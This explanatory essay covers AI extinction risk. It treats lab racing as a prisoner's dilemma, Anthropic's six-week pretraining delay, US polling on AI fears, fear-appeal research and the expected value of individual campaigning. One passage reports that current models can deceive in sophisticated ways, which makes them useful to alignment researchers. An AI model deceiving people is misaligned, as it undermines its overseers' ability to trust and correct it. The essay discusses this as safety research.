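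Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues against Plan C, which Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, the safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, make it as safe as they can, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin objects that any group can decide it is the good one, and that a head start helps a reckless company as much as a careful one. If every laboratory reasons this way, they all race. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he would much prefer a pause by everyone, including governments, and failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Plan C is for when both fail. But preparing for Plan C may make either pause harder to reach, since rivals see only a company going as fast as it can.

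Insiders also say that safety research needs the best models. Amodei compares trying to fix alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, whereas he calls today's "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to today's models, but not to build stronger ones before researchers have finished studying the current ones. Amodei accepts this, and uses the point to argue for a slower pace. The need for access isn't an especially good reason to work for a developer either, if outside evaluators can get the same access.

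The remaining reason to continue is the benefits AI could bring. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate, though, the benefits are a stronger reason to build AI eventually than to build it quickly. If a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.4 per cent of people, as in the earlier example, and the risk of everyone dying is 10 per cent, the delay saves lives on average as long as it reduces that risk by more than a twenty-fifth.

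### Pay and status

The simplest explanation is that these jobs pay extremely well. Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his own shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent higher chance of surviving. Zeteo's journalists doubted that he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic went public.

Thomas may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade. Suppose Omar, an engineer, has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks his resignation would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10 to him, counting only his own survival, so he stays. It is also worth $10 to every other American, or more than $3 billion in total, so they would all be better off paying him to leave. Omar can be sincere about the danger and still stay, because resigning would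 barely improve his own chance of survival.

Alexander points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, which is good evidence that money didn't create their fears. Money could still influence what they do about those fears, and how easily they believe that their own laboratory is one of the careful ones. Status may have a similar effect, since few people get to shape a technology this important, and those who leave lose their say in it.

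The agreement among those who remain is also easy to overrate. Alex Turner, whose job at Google DeepMind was to work out how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June and supported Coxon in September. Others who find the reasons for staying unconvincing never apply. A laboratory could therefore be full of thoughtful people who accept those reasons even if most thoughtful people would reject them.

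### The race as a game

The July statement says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly in a comment beneath it that the world is in a deadly race and "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A simple game shows how people who all understand the danger can end up in such a race.

Two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. Each one's payoff is the money and influence it gains, minus the harm it expects to suffer along with everyone else. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for most of what follows.

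| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 3 − 2 = 1<br>B: 3 − 2 = 1 | A: 0 − 8 = −8<br>B: 10 − 8 = 2 |
| **A races** | A: 10 − 8 = 2<br>B: 0 − 8 = −8 | A: 3 − 10 = −7<br>B: 3 − 10 = −7 |

If B pauses, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. If B races, A gets −7 by racing and −8 by pausing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get −7, although each would have got 1 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A would prefer to race even if it were certain that B would pause.

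If the gain from racing alone falls from 10 to 8, a lone racer gets 8 − 8 = 0, less than the 1 it would get by pausing with its rival. Mutual pausing is now stable, because neither laboratory gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a laboratory that pauses while the other races still gets −8 instead of −7. Which outcome occurs depends on what each laboratory expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, A expects 9*p* − 8 from pausing and 7*p* − 7 from racing, so pausing is better when *p* is more than a half. A therefore needs good evidence that B will pause, though not certainty, and verification helps provide that evidence.

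Governments could reduce the reward for racing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory testing of frontier models and a government power to block unsafe ones, as regulators do with aircraft. A laboratory that can't release what it builds has less reason to race. The US government already exercised a power like this in June, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. The evaluators inside Anthropic, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, could supply the verification. However, someone must first decide what counts as pausing, because laboratories can't check each other's compliance with an undefined rule. Noahpinion, an economics blog, raises the question of what "pacing" the frontier would mean.

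The game also poses a problem for anyone who says they race for safety. If B races, the harm is 8 when A pauses and 10 when A races too. If B pauses, the harm is 2 when A pauses and 8 when A races. If A cared only about reducing harm, it would therefore pause whatever B did, so racing is attractive because of the gain. To defend racing on safety grounds, A has to change the numbers and claim that B racing alone would do more harm than both racing, say 12 compared with 10. Amodei believes something like this about authoritarian states. The claim is harder to believe of every rival, though each laboratory has an interest in believing it.

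Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks the usual argument against pausing alone ignores the possibility of changing course. He proposes that one laboratory stop work on capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. This matters because real laboratories choose again every few months. With the original numbers, a laboratory that breaks a mutual pause gets 2 points instead of 1 at first, but if its rival then races too, it loses 8 points in every later round. Cheating therefore loses points overall unless the first round decides everything, which is what people expect if a few months' lead could produce superintelligence. Irving also warns that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, so even a conditional pause would be hard to arrange.

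### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, and it wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

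Amodei still calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits, the danger of authoritarian states developing it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic itself would make that judgement, and its head of alignment science had said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

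The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is much smaller than 42 days because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. If its staff develop better methods in December, Anthropic can still use them in January.

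Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. Lifland expects more from this promise, estimating that keeping it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland's group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

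Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurd. He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, the waits add up to 84 days. He also objects to Amodei waiting for a law before accepting the longer period. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. Someone who thinks a rival would do more harm alone will not accept that principle, but going by the numbers in the game, a laboratory can follow it without being naive about its rivals.

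It may be better to judge the delay by how much it improves security and alignment, Anthropic's stated aim, than by counting days. If it prevents the theft of a dangerous model, it could be worth far more than three days. Dearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than the wait alone. Even so, six weeks is short compared with the 6 to 12 months that Christiano thinks the companies' security repairs could take.

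Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably than either commenter's guess.

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic. Parekh, citing a Reuters report, writes that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. In the game, a laboratory that pauses alone gains nothing, so investors either thought six weeks too short to matter or saw some commercial value in caution. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that competition rules out even a short pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had drawn a different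 lesson from Anthropic's position in September. He noted that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he didn't think the industry should set its own pace.

Longer pauses are harder. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. It would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as it could without losing. But Amodei says US companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even a pause of a year or two would usually outlast that lead, so it would require either an agreement with China or export controls strict enough to hold Chinese developers back.

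## Why worried individuals feel powerless, and how far they are right

Even Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, thinks completely stopping AI development is infeasible. A nurse or an accountant who shares his fears has far less influence. Polls suggest that Americans are worried about AI, distrust the institutions that could restrain it, and rarely treat it as a political priority.

### Widespread concern and little control

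*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Fifty-seven per cent said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 13 per cent said they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control had risen from 55 to 61 per cent in a year.

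These answers are about everyday AI. Someone who can't get past her bank's chatbot may feel she has no control and still dismiss the idea of extinction from AI. People who rated AI's risks as high most often gave the weakening of human skills and relationships as their reason. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many people feel helpless about a catastrophe.

People seem to see AI as something that happens to them, and that would be true of an AI catastrophe, which nobody could opt out of. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Wiblin that people chose to go on the internet in the 1990s, but now they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Wiblin replied that anyone who dislikes smartphones can do without one, but nobody can opt out of losing their job to a machine.

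Concern has grown slightly since then. It stood at 52 per cent in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In Pew's global survey, only Italians were as worried as Americans, and the figure in South Korea was 16 per cent, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

Some newer polls include direct questions about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's resignation, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, but 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop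 and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Many people therefore want safety standards but have little trust in either the companies that would have to meet them or the government that would regulate those companies.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. If the subject becomes partisan, campaigners may find it easier to recruit supporters on one side and harder to pass laws that need support from both.

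### Why concern rarely becomes a priority

Many people who expect a disaster don't make it a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

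The headline is unfair to voters. A voter who can't pay the rent may name the cost of living and health care as their main concerns and still be afraid of AI. UCL's survey of researchers had the same limitation.

Polls also leave it unclear what people mean when they say they are concerned. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) points out that they might mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. It therefore asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72 per cent said only a little or not at all. The survey took place in April 2023, before most of the publicity about extinction.

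Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses are easier to imagine, and that people may feel more able to do something about them. For example, someone who fears losing her job may worry about how to retrain, while someone who fears extinction may have no plan to think about. Rethink Priorities didn't test this explanation, but psychologists have studied a similar idea for decades.

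### Fear without a remedy

In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain why frightening messages only sometimes change behaviour. In her model, people first judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they judge their *efficacy*, which covers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

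People who feel threatened try to control the danger if they feel able to. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever warned them. For example, if the residents of a town hear that their river will flood tonight and that there are sandbags at the school, many will go and fetch some. If they hear only about the flood and have no way to leave, some will decide that the forecasters are exaggerating.

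The warning that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone describes the largest possible threat, and most people don't know what they could do about it. Witte's model would predict a lot of avoidance in this situation, which is consistent with the poll finding that some voters think extinction is likely but don't make it a priority. But the poll doesn't confirm the model, because those voters may find other problems more urgent or may not have believed their own answer.

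Researchers have combined the results of many experiments on fear appeals, most of them about health. Witte and Mike Allen concluded in 2000 that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also gave people a strong sense of efficacy, and that strong fear appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive reactions. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues looked only at the few experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and found that raising the threat helped only when efficacy was high.

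The largest of these reviews, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, is more favourable to fear appeals. Across 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, fear appeals raised a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of those who didn't. Messages that told people what they could do worked better, but the review found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. It therefore supports the advice to include a remedy, but not the popular claim that frightening people without one makes them do less.

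It is uncertain how well any of this applies to AI. A smoker who quits protects her own lungs whatever other smokers do, but someone who writes to a senator about AI can succeed only if thousands of others write too. She therefore has to believe in the group's efficacy as well as her own. In a 2008 review of research on collective action, Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues found that people were more likely to take part if they believed the group could succeed, identified with it and felt a sense of injustice. A sense of injustice over AI may be growing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

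To test Witte's model on AI, researchers could give people a mild or an alarming account of the risk, with or without a specific action that might help, then count how many wrote to their representative. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments varied what people read about AI's dangers and benefits, but not whether they felt able to act. The study of the Harvard event on AI risk didn't measure efficacy.

### What warnings about extinction have achieved

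At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed it with a moderator who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 of the roughly 180 people present who answered surveys both before and after. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of two or three people. The median estimate of the risk rose more, from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

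The event mostly persuaded newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a trend.

These results are weak evidence about the public, because people chose to attend an evening lecture with an alarming title. In a 2024 survey, only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence about a global priority. Soares and the moderator also wrote the study. Although the survey was anonymous, some listeners may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, perhaps because some of them left unconvinced.

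Even a perfect sample would have shown only a change of opinion. The question was about what the world should do, and people could agree without having to do anything themselves. Nobody asked the audience what they intended to do, or checked a month later whether anyone had done it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to measuring motivation. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

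Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can only rank messages against each other. People vote for the best and worst message in each answer, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would get people to act. Each theme has only three messages, so one badly worded message can pull down the whole theme, as Trippenbach and colleagues found with a line about an AI therapist in the mental health theme. Choosing a message on a screen is also much easier than phoning a politician. In the study's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected this to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

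Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations, want to mobilise the public so that governments pass laws against AI's dangers, including catastrophic ones. They argue that anger about lost jobs or chatbots that harm children could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the anger might instead produce only a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots.

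They offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of the danger. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Feeling powerless could explain the ranking equally well. Their claim that public concern about loss of control was holding steady is also harder to defend after YouGov's newer figures, at least among liberals.

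### What one person's effort is worth

People can feel powerless when they are not. Suppose 100,000 people campaign for an AI safety law and raise its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and the law would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

On average, the campaign lowers the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. Divided equally among 100,000 campaigners, that is 5 in a billion each. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each campaigner saves 41 lives on average, although by far the most likely result is that the campaign makes no difference.

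A campaigner who thinks only of her own survival is right to feel powerless. She is in the same position as Omar, the engineer who kept his shares. If her life is valued at $10 million, reducing her risk of death by 5 in a billion is worth 5 cents to her. This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if everyone helped, but nobody gains much by helping alone.

The result depends heavily on the figures. A law that removed a twentieth of the risk of extinction would lower it by 1 percentage point on Ewa's estimate of 20 per cent, but by only 0.006 points on Finn's estimate of 0.12 per cent. Finn may also doubt that the campaign would have much effect on politicians.

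| | Ewa | Finn | Finn, if the campaign is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 20% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Reduction from the law, in percentage points | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Increase in the law's chance of passing, in percentage points | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average lives saved per campaigner | 41 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Saving a quarter of a life is still a good use of a few evenings, but Finn may save more by donating. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000. Instead of spending 50 hours on the campaign, he could work those hours at $30 an hour and donate the $1,500, which would save about 0.3 lives. That is slightly more than the campaign saves in the second column and 12 times what it saves in the third. For Ewa, the campaign is more than 100 times better than the donation.

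A law could also do harm, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful country. If Ewa thinks the law has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by one point, the average reduction falls to 0.2 points, and each campaigner saves about eight lives on average. If she has the probabilities reversed, each campaigner instead causes about eight deaths. Choosing the right law can therefore matter more than recruiting another thousand supporters.

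These figures are all averages, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person would add. Suppose a campaign's influence grows with the square root of its size, so that four times as many people have twice the effect. One more person then adds only half the average, or about 20 lives in Ewa's case.

The difference can be much larger if politicians respond only when a campaign reaches a certain size. Suppose they act if at least 100,000 people sign a petition. One more signature then matters only if exactly 99,999 others sign. If the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 50,000 to 149,999, the chance of this is 1 in 100,000, and one more signature is again worth 41 lives on average. People who expect a campaign to fall far short are therefore right that signing would achieve little, but if everyone reasons this way, their expectation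 will cause the campaign to fall short.

### What people can do

The calculation treats all campaigners as alike, but their opportunities differ widely. A machine-learning engineer can do things that a retired teacher can't, but the teacher may live in the district of a legislator who sits on a relevant committee.

| Action | Who can do it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Contact legislators | Any constituent | Good on some other issues |
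| Protest | Almost anyone in a free country | Mixed, and depends on conduct |
| Donate | Anyone with money to spare | Depends on the recipient, and hard to measure |
| Change career | People with useful skills | A few clear cases |
| Report wrongdoing | Mostly people inside AI companies | A few clear cases |

*Contacting legislators* has some of the best evidence, because researchers can test it experimentally. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) chose Michigan state legislators at random and arranged for constituents to phone them about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points. The effect on an AI law would probably be smaller, because AI companies can pay lobbyists to oppose it, whereas the anti-bullying bill faced little such lobbying. But a legislator who hears that 86 per cent of voters support safety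 standards has little to fear from voting for them.

People who lobbied for AI regulation in California got part of what they wanted. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, but the governor vetoed it after much of the industry objected. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Nobody can say how much letters from ordinary people contributed to that result.

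Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with influencing a policy since 1945. This shows that organised groups can succeed, but not how often, because the research doesn't count those that failed.

Protest can help or hurt a cause. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, who by then were the party of civil rights, while violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans. The comparison with AI is loose, because civil rights protesters could point to injustices that people could see on television, and there are no such pictures of a future catastrophe.

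*Donations* are open to anyone with money to spare, but their effect is harder to trace than it looks. If a safety organisation needs $1 million and a rich foundation will cover whatever the public doesn't give, a $1,000 gift leaves the organisation's budget unchanged and frees $1,000 for whatever the foundation would fund next. Small donors may therefore do more good by funding groups that large foundations can't or won't support.

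*Changing career can achieve more than any of these* for a small number of people. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, so the people who designed and ran those tests influenced a decision worth a great deal of money. But someone who takes such a job adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's, plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere. If the runner-up would have done the job 90 per cent as well, that difference is a tenth of the job's value. The case for moving is strongest where employers can't find enough good candidates. The job doesn't have to be in research, since governments also need people who understand AI to write and enforce rules.

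*Reporting wrongdoing* is possible for even fewer people, but it has had quick results. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. But changing an embarrassing contract is much easier than slowing down research. Whistleblowers can also lose their careers, though California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

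These actions also support one another. A legislator can do more with a report from an insider, and an insider is more likely to speak up if the public will listen. The effect of each action therefore depends on how many people are taking the others, which makes it even harder to tell how much any one person contributed.

### Fatalism

Some people think it is too late to act. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports "suspicion, mistrust and fatalism" in young Americans' views of AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, suggests that many adults also expect AI to advance regardless of what they want. Of the 2,000 Americans polled, 64 per cent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe, or that nobody should ever build it. Yet 67 per cent expected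 it to be built, and only 23 per cent thought that something would prevent it.

At least 31 per cent must have given both answers. Some of them may expect developers to make the technology safe first, so they aren't necessarily fatalists. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, and respondents read a description of superintelligence's possible benefits and risks before they answered. But people who knew more about AI were more likely to expect superhuman AI (77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of those who knew least), so ignorance does not explain the sense of inevitability.

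Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post is the best-known statement of despair about AI. He proposed that people aim to die with more dignity rather than expect to survive. He measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, so efforts to improve those odds still counted, though many readers took the post as advice to give up. Each doubling of the odds earns one point, so raising them from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 earns as much dignity as raising them from even to two to one in favor. He also warned against desperate or unethical schemes, which he expected to make things worse.

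Yudkowsky was therefore pessimistic about the outcome but thought effort had value. On his scale, people who think survival very unlikely still have a reason to work on it. Counting lives also gives them a reason, because raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would save about 8.2 million people on average, though going from even odds to two to one in favour would save 1.4 billion.

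A true fatalist believes nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the *idle argument*: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *because* you call the doctor. Similarly, even if someone could know that humanity will survive AI, it might survive only because people worked on safety.

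A more careful fatalist could say that the forces behind AI are so strong that nobody's efforts will matter in practice. The evidence for this is mixed. Competition keeps the laboratories racing, and most voters have other priorities. But Anthropic delayed a training run, OpenAI shelved a model, and California passed a law on its second attempt. These steps fall far short of what Yudkowsky thinks is necessary, but someone who thinks the problem is easier could take more hope from them.

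### Living with the risk

People worried about AI don't have to organise their lives around it. In 1948 the writer C. S. Lewis gave similar advice about the atomic bomb. He thought that if it came, people should be "doing sensible and human things" such as working, teaching and playing tennis, rather than huddling together in fear. He meant that dread spoils the time people have and does nothing to help prevent a war. He was not arguing against efforts to prevent one.

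Ordinary plans also remain sensible under most estimates of the risk. Suppose Ewa thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. Her pension would be useless in that case, but she will need it in the other 80 per cent of cases. On average, a pound saved is worth a fifth less to her than it would be without the risk, so she has a reason to save slightly less, but not to stop. Only someone who is nearly as certain as Yudkowsky, and who also expects extinction soon, has good reason to abandon long-term plans.

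It is harder to say whether people who accept Ewa's figures are entitled to do nothing. If a few evenings of campaigning save 41 lives on average, staying at home seems difficult to defend. But most people decline to give $5,000 to a charity that would probably save a child, and few others think them wicked for it. Someone who considers that acceptable can't easily condemn people who ignore AI, particularly since the figure of 41 lives depends on guesses, unlike the charity's results. Someone who thinks people ought to give much more to charity will probably think that those who accept Ewa's figures owe something too, though what Finn owes may be money for malaria nets.
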